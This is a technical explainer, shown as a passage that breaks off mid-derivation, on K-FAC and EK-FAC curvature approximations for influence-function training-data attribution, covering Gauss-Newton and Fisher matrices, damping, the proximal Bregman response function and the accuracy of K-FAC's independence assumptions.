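# K-FAC and EK-FAC curvature approximations for training-data attribution

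## Influence functions and the matrix they must invert

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) and its refinement EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) approximate the very large matrix that describes how a neural network's training loss curves around the trained parameters. James Martens and Roger Grosse devised K-FAC in 2015 to speed up training. Researchers now also use both approximations for training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model.

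Influence functions connect curvature approximation to training-data attribution. An influence function is a first-order estimate of how a model's output changes when the weight of one training example changes. Frank Hampel introduced the idea into statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Computing the estimate requires the inverse of the curvature matrix, which long limited the method to small models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to compute influences for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier case was a vision model with 300 million parameters.

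### The influence score

Training chooses the parameters θ to make the average loss over N examples small:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Here zᵢ is the i-th example and L measures how badly the model does on it. Now let one example, zₘ, enter the sum again with a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become a function of ε, and at the new minimum the gradient (the vector of slopes, one per parameter) is still zero:

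∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(zₘ, θ(ε)) = 0

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, get the influence function by differentiating a condition of this kind with respect to ε. At ε = 0 the result is

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(zₘ, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, with one row and one column per parameter. People rarely care about the parameters as such. They care about some measurable output f(θ), such as the log-probability of a particular completion. The test example or completion whose causes they are looking for is the query, and the chain rule turns the shift in parameters into a shift in f:

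influence of zₘ on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θ)

In words: minus the query gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the training gradient. Multiplying by ε = 1/N estimates the effect of adding one copy of zₘ, and ε = −1/N the effect of removing it. (Many papers define the score by removal and so drop the minus sign.)

The formula can be checked on a model with a single parameter θ, fit to N data points by minimizing the average of the squared error L = ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean of the data, H equals 1, and the gradient for zₘ is θ − zₘ. The formula then predicts that adding one more copy of zₘ moves θ by (zₘ − θ)/N, while the true movement is (zₘ − θ)/(N + 1). The estimate is slightly too large because the formula is a first-order approximation, but the error is negligible for large N.

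With many parameters, the eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its direction. The influence is a sum over these directions, in which each term is the query gradient's component times the training gradient's component, divided by the curvature. Flat directions therefore count for more, because the data constrain the parameters only weakly along them and a small push from one example moves the parameters a long way. Replacing H with the identity matrix removes this weighting and leaves a plain dot product of the two gradients, which some attribution methods use.

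Multiplying ∇f(θ)ᵀ by H⁻¹ first saves computation because the result depends only on the query. One can compute it once and then take its dot product with the gradient of every candidate training example. This product of an inverse curvature matrix and a gradient is called an inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP), even when another matrix replaces the Hessian.

### Why the Gauss-Newton matrix replaces the Hessian

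The derivation assumed that the loss has a unique best θ and that training reached it. Large networks satisfy neither assumption. They usually have more parameters than the data can determine, so many settings fit equally well. H has zero eigenvalues along the directions that connect these settings, so it has no inverse. Engineers also stop training before convergence, to save money or avoid overfitting. H can then have negative eigenvalues, each of which flips the sign of its direction's contribution, making it unclear what the computed influence estimates.

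The usual repair begins by splitting the Hessian in two. A network maps parameters to outputs (for a classifier, the logits, one raw score per class), and the loss maps outputs to a number. Differentiating this composition twice gives H = G + R, with

G = average over examples of Jᵀ Hₒ J

J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and Hₒ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. R sums the second derivatives of each output with respect to the parameters, weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. Dropping R is equivalent to treating the network as linear in its parameters while keeping the loss's curvature with respect to the outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, G has no negative eigenvalues.

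Dropping R can introduce error, but Hong and colleagues describe cases where the error is small. R nearly vanishes when the model fits every training example almost perfectly, because the slope is then close to zero on each example. Reaching a minimum is not enough, since the slopes there may only cancel on average. R also nearly vanishes in very wide networks, which stay close to linear throughout training. With piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, R is zero inside each layer's own block of the matrix, but not between layers. Outside these cases, R may contain real curvature of either sign. Optimisation researchers came to prefer G largely for its numerical stability, which does not show that attribution can ignore R.

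G has another attraction, which is that one can estimate it from gradients alone. For the usual losses it equals the Fisher matrix, defined as

F = average of g̃ g̃ᵀ, with g̃ = ∇ log p(ŷ | x, θ)

where x runs over the training inputs and the label ŷ is a random draw from the model's own predicted distribution. Such a g̃ is a pseudo-gradient: the gradient of the log-probability of a label the model produced, in place of the label in the training set. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, work through the equality for softmax cross-entropy, the standard loss of classifiers and language models (minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the right label). The slope of that loss in the logits is p − ŷ, the predicted probabilities minus the label written as a vector with a single 1. Averaging the product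 of this slope with its own transpose over sampled labels gives diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is exactly Hₒ. Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, state the general condition: the matrices coincide when the expected output curvature is the same under the true labels as under the model's. For softmax cross-entropy Hₒ contains no label at all, so the condition always holds.

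The sampling is easy to skip by accident, since training code already computes gradients for the true labels. If a two-class model gives 90% to the correct class, the curvature in either logit is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With sampled labels, the squared slope is 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 one time in ten, which averages to the correct 0.09. With the training label, it is 0.01 every time, which is too small by a factor of nine, and that factor grows as the model becomes more confident. Machine-learning papers call the matrix built from training labels the "empirical Fisher". *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Hennig and Balles, 2019) points out that statisticians often use the same phrase for the sampled-label version, so readers can't tell from the name alone which matrix was computed.

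### Damping and the proximal Bregman response function

G can still have zero eigenvalues. Damping makes it invertible by adding a positive constant λ to every eigenvalue, so the score uses (G + λI)⁻¹. This barely affects directions with curvature well above λ, while directions with curvature well below λ are all scaled by about 1/λ. If λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, curvature has almost no effect and the score is roughly the plain dot product divided by λ. There is no agreed value for λ. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) used 0.001, while *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used 0.00000001, just enough to avoid numerical instability.

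After two substitutions (G for H, then λ) it is fair to ask what the score still estimates. The 2022 work supplies an answer, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θₛ be the parameters at which training actually stopped, and h(θ, x) the model's outputs on input x. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θₛ, xᵢ)) + ε L(zₘ, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, the loss at the new outputs minus a linear extrapolation of the loss from the old outputs. It is zero when the outputs have not changed and, for a convex loss, never negative. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimizing this first term is equivalent to training on the old model's predictions instead of the labels. Minimizing the full objective fits one example a little better (or worse, for negative ε) while keeping the model close to the trained one in both outputs and weights.

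At ε = 0 the minimiser is θₛ itself, whether or not training had converged. The slope of Dᵢ in the outputs is also zero there, and since every term of R carries such a slope as a factor, R drops out exactly. What remains is G, plus λI from the last term:

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ, θₛ)

So the damped Gauss-Newton score is the exact first-order influence for a different problem, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) repeats this point to justify its own use of G. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a classical response to the original formula's poor performance in practice.

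It is debatable whether influence functions should target the PBRF rather than retraining. Bae and colleagues attribute the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining to five sources: retraining starts from scratch while influence functions start from the trained model, damping keeps the parameters near their trained values, training had not converged, the estimate is only first-order, and the IHVP solver is inexact. The first three, which dominated in their experiments, are differences between the PBRF and retraining, and the last two are errors in approximating the PBRF. Bae and colleagues argue that the lack of convergence favours influence functions, because retraining a half-trained network mixes the effect of removing the example with the effect of training for longer. Grosse and colleagues, however, expect the PBRF to be too local to capture large reorganisations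 during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, and they did not test how well it captures the training phenomena they care about. The PBRF may be enough for finding documents that push a model towards a behaviour, but predicting whether deleting them would remove the behaviour requires estimating the effect of retraining.

### The size of the matrix, and the iterative way round it

A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, a modest size for a language model, has 768 × 3,072 = 2.36 million weights, leaving biases aside. The part of G for this layer alone has 2.36 million rows and columns. That is about 5.6 trillion entries, or 22 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Inverting a matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its number of rows, so inverting this part would take on the order of 10¹⁹ operations. A whole model has many such layers, and the full matrix also has entries for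 every pair of weights in different layers.

The older solution, LiSSA, avoids forming the matrix. Automatic differentiation can multiply G by a vector directly, with roughly twice the computation of a standard backward pass according to Botev and colleagues, and LiSSA builds an IHVP from many such products. Starting from r₀ = v, the query gradient, it repeats rⱼ = v + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) rⱼ₋₁, where G̃ is an estimate of G from a fresh minibatch and α is a step size. This is the matrix form of the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, and αrⱼ approaches (G + λI)⁻¹v if α is small enough. The sharpest direction in the loss limits the size of α, so the flat directions, which carry the most weight in an influence score, converge very slowly. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J steps acts like extra damping of about 1/(αJ). With α = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, that is 0.1, a hundred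 times the 0.001 mentioned above. Accurate answers often take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and every new query needs its own solve, whereas K-FAC needs one inversion for all queries.

### Kronecker products

K-FAC gets its cheap inverse from a special matrix structure. The Kronecker product A ⊗ S multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S and lays out the resulting blocks in A's pattern:

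```
A = | 2  1 |    S = | 1  0 |    A ⊗ S = | 2  0  1  0 |
    | 1  1 |        | 0  3 |            | 0  6  0  3 |


| 1  0  1  0 |


| 0  3  0  3 |
```

Two small matrices thus stand for a large one. A 768-by-768 matrix and a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix have a Kronecker product with 2.36 million rows, the size of the block above. The inverse keeps the same form:

(A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹

In the example A⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), S⁻¹ has 1 and 1/3 on its diagonal, and multiplying A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹ by the 4-by-4 matrix does give the identity. Even the large inverse never has to exist in memory. Write the layer's gradient as a matrix V with the shape of the weights, 3,072 by 768, and let vec(V) be the long vector made by stacking its columns. Then, for symmetric A,

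(A ⊗ S)⁻¹ vec(V) = vec(S⁻¹ V A⁻¹)

and the IHVP for the layer comes down to two ordinary matrix multiplications.

With damping, one generally can't invert the two factors separately, because A ⊗ S + λI is generally not a Kronecker product. However, the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of A and S, and its eigenvalues are the products of their eigenvalues. One can therefore apply the damped inverse by rotating the gradient into this eigenbasis, dividing each component by its eigenvalue plus λ, and rotating back.

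### Scoring an attribution method against retraining

Influence estimates are commonly tested against either the PBRF or actual retraining. For the retraining test, *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defined the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well attribution scores predict the effect of changing the training set. An evaluator retrains the model on random subsets of the training data and records each model's output f for a query. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in it. For influence functions, this sum follows from the first-order approximation, which is linear in the example weights. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs across subsets, averaged over queries. A score of 1 means the predictions order the subsets perfectly, and 0 means there is no rank correlation.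 Because only ranks count, a method can misjudge the size of every effect by the same positive factor without lowering its LDS.

The usual setting is 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set, with several models trained on each subset under different random seeds. The number of seeds varies widely. Bae and colleagues (2024) used 5 for language modelling, 20 for the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 100 for small regression tasks, which required between 500 and 10,000 trained models per task. Hong and colleagues used 50 seeds. The benchmark in *dattri*, a software library for attribution (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), uses 50 half-size subsets and one model for each.

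These choices affect the score. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show that seed noise shrinks the measured correlation by a factor of √(1 + s/R), where R is the number of seeds and s is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The formula is exact for ordinary correlation and a close approximation for rank correlation. They estimated a median s of 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2 on the WikiText-2 corpus. With five seeds, a flawless method would score about 0.77 on the first task and 0.96 on the second. An LDS of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and the seed count, and the safest comparisons are between methods scored on the same retrained models.

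## How K-FAC approximates the curvature matrix

*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC to reduce the computation needed for natural-gradient training. Ordinary gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of change in the parameters, whereas natural-gradient descent measures change in the model's predicted distribution instead. It finds its direction by multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher matrix. F equals G for the usual losses, so an influence function needs the same kind of product, but with the gradient of a query in place of the gradient of the training loss.

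An earlier method, Hessian-free optimization, approximated this product iteratively. One update could take hundreds of multiplications by the curvature matrix, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. The method also had to estimate curvature from a limited batch of data, because the exact matrix has no compact summary to store and update as new data arrive. K-FAC provides an approximate summary consisting of two modest matrices per layer, whose size does not depend on how much data went into them.

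The core idea of K-FAC appeared earlier in Heskes (2000), *On "Natural" Learning and Pruning in Multilayered Perceptrons*, which used a layer-by-layer approximation of the Fisher matrix to speed up learning and to prune networks (remove weights that matter little). Martens and Grosse describe this approximation as similar to the simpler of their two versions, with the same easily computed inverse, but they changed much of the rest of the method. Heskes computed the gradient statistics exactly, which becomes slow when a network has many outputs, whereas K-FAC estimates them by sampling labels from the model. K-FAC also adjusts the damping during training instead of keeping it at a value set by hand, as Heskes did.

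Both methods exploit the form of a layer's gradient. Let a be the vector of activations entering a layer, with an extra 1 at the end to account for the bias, and let W be the layer's weights. The layer computes the weighted sums u = Wa. Let s be the pseudo-gradient with respect to u. Backpropagation then gives the pseudo-gradient with respect to the weights as the matrix saᵀ, and stacking its columns gives the vector a ⊗ s. For any two layers i and j, the corresponding block of G is therefore

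Gᵢⱼ = E[(aᵢ ⊗ sᵢ)(aⱼ ⊗ sⱼ)ᵀ] = E[aᵢaⱼᵀ ⊗ sᵢsⱼᵀ]

where E is the average over training inputs and sampled labels. K-FAC simplifies this expression by assuming that different layers are independent of each other, and that a layer's activations are independent of its pseudo-gradients.

### Treating layers as independent

K-FAC sets Gᵢⱼ to zero whenever i and j are different layers. Inverting G then only requires inverting each layer's block separately.

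The discarded blocks describe how changes in different layers combine. Take a network with two layers of one weight each, f = w₂w₁x, with squared error as its loss and inputs whose mean square is 1. At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the matrices are

```
G = | 1  1 |      without cross-layer entries:  | 1  0 |
    | 1  1 |                                    | 0  1 |
```

Raising w₁ slightly and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged to first order, so G has zero curvature in that direction, while the simplified matrix has a curvature of 1. In the direction that raises both weights equally, G has a curvature of 2 and the simplified matrix still has 1. Every example's gradient in this network points along this second direction, so with little damping the simplified matrix roughly doubles every influence score. With a chain of L such layers, it multiplies every score by about L. A common factor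 would not change which training examples rank highest, but in a real network the error varies by direction and can change the ranking.

Martens and Grosse did not argue that the cross-layer blocks of the Fisher matrix are small, and in the network they examined the blocks were not small. They justified the block structure for the inverse. Pseudo-gradients average to zero, so F is their covariance matrix, and the inverse of a covariance matrix has a useful interpretation: up to scale and sign, the off-diagonal entries in each row are the coefficients of the best linear prediction of one variable from all the others. An entry of the inverse is small when one variable adds little to the prediction of another beyond what the remaining variables already provide, even if the two are strongly correlated. To predict the pseudo-gradient of one weight, the other weights in the same layer should be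 the most useful, so the largest entries of F⁻¹ should lie in the blocks along the diagonal. (The two-weight network above is the worst case for this reasoning, because neither layer has another weight to predict from.)

A matrix is exactly block-diagonal whenever its inverse is. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) describes K-FAC as having a block-diagonal inverse and hence a block-diagonal Fisher matrix. However, a good approximation of the inverse need not correspond to a good approximation of the matrix. In Martens and Grosse's example, removing the cross-layer blocks gave a rather poor approximation of the matrix but a reasonably good approximation of its inverse. That is encouraging for attribution, which also uses the inverse. But they computed the inverse with damping, which itself favours block structure because the inverse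 is close to I/λ when λ is far above all the eigenvalues, whatever the cross-layer blocks contain. The result may therefore not hold for the very small λ that some attribution studies use.

Martens and Grosse also proposed a more accurate version of K-FAC that treats the inverse as block-tridiagonal, with nonzero blocks only between a layer and itself or the layers directly above and below it. Backpropagation passes information only between neighbouring layers, so a weight's gradient should be best predicted by the gradients of other weights in its layer, followed by those in neighbouring layers. This version approximated the inverse significantly better, even in the diagonal blocks, and typically made 25% to 40% more progress per training step. Each step took longer, however, so the gain per second was only moderate, and Martens and Grosse concluded that the block-diagonal version was probably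 the better choice overall. For attribution, the block-diagonal version also makes the influence score a sum with one term per layer, which shows how much each layer contributes. The block-tridiagonal version is also harder to damp, since Martens and Grosse saw no clear way to invert it efficiently after adding λ to its diagonal.

If activations and pseudo-gradients are independent, the cross-layer block Gᵢⱼ is E[aᵢaⱼᵀ] ⊗ E[sᵢsⱼᵀ], which is small when either average is small. The activation average is small if the two layers' activations are centred on zero and nearly uncorrelated. It can't be exactly zero, because every layer's activation vector includes a constant 1 for the bias. Backpropagation computes the earlier layer's pseudo-gradient by multiplying the later layer's by the derivatives that connect them. If those derivatives change sign from input to input, their effects can cancel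 in the pseudo-gradient average. In a purely linear network the derivatives are the same for every input, so this cancellation doesn't occur. None of this guarantees that the cross-layer terms are small in a trained transformer, so one would have to measure them there.

### Treating activations as independent of pseudo-gradients

Even a single layer's block is far too large to store for a modern network. K-FAC therefore replaces the average of a Kronecker product with the Kronecker product of two averages:

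E[aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ssᵀ] = A ⊗ S

A has one row and column per input to the layer, plus one for the bias, and its entries measure how strongly pairs of inputs are active together. S has one row and column per output of the layer, and it measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in those outputs, singly and in pairs. (Martens and Grosse write G for the matrix called S here, which is not the Gauss-Newton matrix.)

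For the weight from input k to output p and the weight from input l to output q, the exact entry in the block is E[aₖaₗsₚs_q]. K-FAC replaces this with E[aₖaₗ] E[sₚs_q], which assumes that the product of the two activations, aₖaₗ, is uncorrelated with the product of the two pseudo-gradients, sₚs_q. The error is the covariance between these products.

Sampling labels from the model provides some of the required independence. For any fixed input, the pseudo-gradient s averages to zero over the model's own labels, so it is uncorrelated with the activations and with every function of them. K-FAC still has to assume that the typical size of s does not depend on a. In a classifier it usually does. When the model is nearly certain, the sampled label almost always matches its prediction and s is tiny, and when the model is unsure, s is often large. K-FAC therefore underestimates the curvature for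 a unit that is active mainly on inputs the model is unsure about. Suppose a is 1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest, while s² averages 1 on that tenth and 0 elsewhere. The true curvature for the weight is 0.1, but K-FAC gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Activation functions create another dependence, because a ReLU unit passes no gradient when it is off, and the layer's inputs determine whether it is off.

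Martens and Grosse called this step a major approximation and thought it unlikely to become exact under any realistic assumptions, or even as a limiting case. They expressed the error in terms of higher-order cumulants, which capture interactions among three or more variables beyond what means and covariances explain. These cumulants are all zero for jointly Gaussian variables. If activations and pseudo-gradients were jointly Gaussian, being uncorrelated would make them independent and the step would be exact, but Martens and Grosse knew of no argument for why they should be close to Gaussian in practice.

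Martens and Grosse compared the approximation with the exact Fisher matrix on a network small enough for the exact matrix to be computed. The network had 256 inputs, four hidden layers of 20 tanh units and 10 outputs, and it classified MNIST handwritten digits shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. They stopped training after seven iterations, at 5% error, and examined the middle four layers. In their plots, the Kronecker-factored matrix reproduced the coarse structure of the exact one. The approximation error, summed over all pairs of weights, was 2894.4, against an upper bound of 4134.6 computed from the higher-order cumulants. These numbers are close, which supports their account of where the error comes from, but neither is relative to the size of the matrix, so they don't show that the error is small. The evidence for accuracy was therefore limited to the plots, which covered one tiny network partway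 through training.

The Kronecker step is exact for linear networks with squared error. *Exact natural gradient in deep linear networks* (Bernacchia, Lengyel and Hennequin, 2018) derived an exact formula for the natural gradient in networks with many layers but no activation functions, and *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (Bae, Zhang and Grosse, 2018) cites it as showing that the Kronecker approximation is exact there. With squared error, sampling a label adds noise to the model's output, and the noise has the same distribution for every input. The pseudo-gradient at any layer is that noise multiplied by a fixed matrix, the product of the weights above the layer, so it is independent of the activations. The argument fails with a softmax output, even for a single linear layer, because the spread of the sampled labels depends on how confident the model is about each input. It therefore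 doesn't apply to language models, which have both softmax outputs and nonlinear layers. Linearity also doesn't justify assuming that layers are independent. In the two-weight network above, which is linear, the Kronecker step is exact, but the cross-layer entries are as large as the diagonal ones.

Heskes offered an interpretation that puts both assumptions into one formula. The block-diagonal matrix with blocks A ⊗ S is the exact curvature of

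D = ½ Σ E[(ΔW a)ᵀ S (ΔW a)]

where the sum runs over layers, ΔW is the change in a layer's weights, and a stays at its value in the original network. D penalizes the change in each layer's output, weighted by how much the predictions depend on it. Because a stays fixed, a change in one layer never reaches the next, and this is how layer independence enters. The Kronecker step enters through S, which is an average over all inputs. Martens and Grosse note that giving each input its own version of S would produce the exact block for every layer.

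The same formula shows that K-FAC influence scores are based on penalizing changes in each layer's output separately, as if the other layers had not moved, whereas the PBRF penalizes changes in the network's final outputs. Two changes that cancel each other further up the network receive no penalty to first order in the PBRF, but K-FAC penalizes both.

### Computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product

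Let V be one layer's part of the query gradient, arranged in the shape of the layer's weights. The layer's IHVP before damping is S⁻¹VA⁻¹, by the Kronecker identities in the previous section. Repeating the calculation for every layer gives the IHVP for the whole network.

For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, inverting A and S takes on the order of M³ + P³ operations, and multiplying by the two inverses takes M²P + MP². With 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the inversions take roughly 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, compared with 10¹⁹ for inverting the full block. The multiplications take about 9 billion operations, as many as passing 3,840 tokens through the layer. A and S together have about 10 million entries, which take up 40 megabytes at 4 bytes each, while the full block takes up 22 terabytes.

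The formula is easiest to interpret for an example that passes through the layer only once, so that its gradient has the form daᵀ, where d is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. (Text passes through once per token, and its gradient is a sum of such terms.) Write q for the query and m for the training example. Up to sign, the layer's contribution to the influence score is

(a_qᵀ A⁻¹ a_m) × (d_qᵀ S⁻¹ d_m)

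The score is large when the two examples activate the layer in similar ways and push its output in similar directions. A⁻¹ gives less weight to activation patterns that are common across the training data, so two examples that share a rare pattern count as more similar than two that share a common one. S⁻¹ likewise gives less weight to output directions that strongly affect the model's predictions. For training, Martens and Grosse prove that an undamped K-FAC step is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent in a transformed network whose activations and pseudo-gradients have zero mean, unit variance and no correlation within a layer.

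### Factored damping

Damping spoils this neat form, because A ⊗ S + λI is generally not a Kronecker product. Martens and Grosse got around the problem by damping each factor separately:

(A + π√λ I) ⊗ (S + (√λ/π) I)

This is a single Kronecker product, so one can invert its two factors as before. The number π (unrelated to the circle constant) divides the damping between A and S according to their scale. In the version they recommend, π² is the average eigenvalue of A divided by the average eigenvalue of S. Multiplying out the brackets gives

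A ⊗ S + λI + π√λ (I ⊗ S) + (√λ/π) (A ⊗ I)

The first two terms are intended. The last two are by-products with no negative eigenvalues, so factored damping always damps at least as much as plain damping.

The excess can be large. For example, if both factors have an average eigenvalue of 1, then π = 1. With λ = 0.001, a direction whose eigenvalue is 1 in A and 0.0001 in S has a curvature of 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011 under plain damping. Under factored damping, its curvature is (1 + 0.0316) × (0.0001 + 0.0316), or about 0.033. Each direction's contribution to an influence score is divided by its damped curvature, so factored damping makes this direction count about thirty times less. Plain damping with a small λ would keep such lopsided directions.

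In training, factored damping often worked better than plain damping, for reasons that Martens and Grosse called "somewhat mysterious". They never found a good value of λ for plain damping. They tentatively suggested that λ had to stay large to compensate for errors in the approximate matrix, and that a large λ hides the low-curvature directions that natural-gradient training is supposed to exploit.

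Attribution has less need for factored damping. As the previous section explained, one can apply plain damping exactly in the eigenbasis of A ⊗ S. Finding the eigenvectors takes more computation than plain inversion, a burden for an optimizer that must repeat the work, but attribution needs them only once. Bae, Zhang and Grosse, who used K-FAC to estimate a model's uncertainty about its weights, write the exactly damped inverse first, then the factored one as an approximation to it.

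### What changes in attribution

The weights change during training, so A and S go out of date. Martens and Grosse therefore kept running averages that gave older minibatches progressively less weight, and to save time they recomputed the inverses only every 20 steps. For attribution the weights are fixed, so one can run the training data, or a large sample of it, through the model once, draw labels from its predictions, and weight every example equally in A and S. The same inverse is used for every query, so it is reasonable to spend more compute on the matrix than would be practical during training, including on re-measuring the eigenvalues for EK-FAC.

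A large sample also removes most of the random error in A and S, but not the error from the two independence assumptions, which would remain even with unlimited data. Attribution lacks the safeguards that limited this error during training. K-FAC as Martens and Grosse designed it uses the approximate inverse only to propose an update. It then multiplies the proposal by the exact Fisher matrix, which takes one matrix-vector product, and uses the result to choose the step length. When they tested K-FAC partway through training an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them), the proposal without this rescaling failed to improve the loss unless the damping was very strong. Their form of momentum also used the exact matrix, and they describe it as compensating for the approximation over many steps. Each step also began with a fresh gradient, so training could recover from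 a poor update.

Computing influence scores multiplies the query gradient by the approximate inverse once, and no later step corrects errors in that inverse. Errors that differ between layers or directions are the serious ones because they can change the ranking of training examples. If K-FAC underestimates one layer's curvature by a factor of ten, that layer contributes up to ten times too much to the sum, and training examples that mainly affect that layer move up the ranking.

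### Good training does not imply accurate curvature

K-FAC became known as an optimizer. On three autoencoder problems, Martens and Grosse found that it made orders of magnitude more progress per step than well-tuned stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, although it was not significantly faster without its own momentum. One might infer from these results that A ⊗ S is close to the true curvature, since K-FAC was designed to imitate natural-gradient descent.

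Some theoretical results also support this. *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that in very wide networks, under specific conditions, layer-wise approximations including K-FAC converge as fast as the exact natural gradient. *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2019) shows that K-FAC reaches a global minimum in wide two-layer ReLU networks, but its speed depends on how evenly the inputs spread over different directions, and it matches the exact method only after a particular transformation of the inputs. Both results concern training speed, and training can be fast even when the curvature matrix is inaccurate. In the chain of one-weight layers, for example, dropping the cross-layer entries makes the natural-gradient step L times too long, but dividing the learning rate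 by L corrects this.

In *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization*, Benzing (2022) tested whether K-FAC works because it approximates the natural gradient. The paper compared K-FAC with exact natural-gradient descent, which is feasible when the curvature is computed from a limited number of examples, because a matrix identity avoids inverting a matrix with one row per parameter. If the approximation explained K-FAC's performance, the exact method should do at least as well. But on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, K-FAC reached a training loss 10 to 20 times lower than the exact method.

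Benzing then ruled out the obvious explanations for why K-FAC outperformed the natural-gradient method. K-FAC normally averages its curvature over many minibatches, which might have given it an advantage, but it still performed better when both methods used the same data. It also performed better on a training set of only 1,000 images, where the natural-gradient method used the exact gradient, Fisher matrix and inverse. The block structure did not explain the result either, because K-FAC outperformed a method that used exact blocks for each layer, and it still performed better on a one-layer network, which has no cross-layer terms to drop.

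K-FAC's advantage over SGD turned out to depend on factored damping. When Benzing replaced it with plain damping, K-FAC performed about as well as SGD. Multiplying out the damped factors produces extra terms that are typically much larger than λI, and strong damping of S brings that factor close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the inverse that K-FAC applies to the gradient is mostly A⁻¹. Benzing showed that an optimizer using only the damped inverse of A updates the weights so as to move a layer's outputs, rather than the weights themselves, along their gradient. A depends on the activations and not on the loss, so this optimizer, called FOOF, uses no second derivatives of the loss. On K-FAC's own training runs, removing S from an update gave equal or greater progress on the current minibatch. When FOOF was used as the optimizer for training, it often outperformed K-FAC, except on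 an autoencoder task.

Benzing also cites convolutional networks as independent evidence. K-FAC requires further assumptions for these networks because they apply the same weights at many positions in an image, and average pooling violates one of those assumptions. K-FAC still trains these networks very well, which is hard to explain if its performance depends on how closely it approximates the Fisher matrix.

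These experiments make fast training weaker evidence of accurate curvature, but they do not show that K-FAC's curvature is inaccurate. Benzing studied only optimization and measured training loss, not the distance between A ⊗ S and the true matrix G. The exact natural gradient did worse than K-FAC in these experiments, so a perfect copy of G would have too. Unlike an optimizer, an influence score has a definite target, the damped inverse of G, and any departure from it is an error even if it would speed up training.

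The result also affects the choice of damping. The K-FAC variant that trained so well used factored damping, while attribution with EK-FAC uses plain damping, which adds λ to each eigenvalue. The evidence from training therefore concerns a different approximate inverse from the one that produces the scores. Using factored damping in attribution to match the optimizer would be a mistake if it had the effect Benzing describes. S would be close to a multiple of the identity, so the score would contain little of the information S is meant to supply, which is how sensitive the model's predictions are to different changes in a layer's output.

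## How EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues

K-FAC's product A ⊗ S determines both which directions in a layer's weight space the inverse rescales and how much it rescales each one. In *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, George, Laurent and colleagues (2018) kept K-FAC's directions but replaced its scaling factors with measured ones. The result is EK-FAC, which *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) calls the de facto standard for applying K-FAC to influence functions.

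To see the two matters apart, write A = Q_A Λ_A Q_Aᵀ, where the columns of Q_A are the eigenvectors of A and the diagonal matrix Λ_A holds its eigenvalues. Do the same for S. Then

A ⊗ S = (Q_A ⊗ Q_S)(Λ_A ⊗ Λ_S)(Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀ

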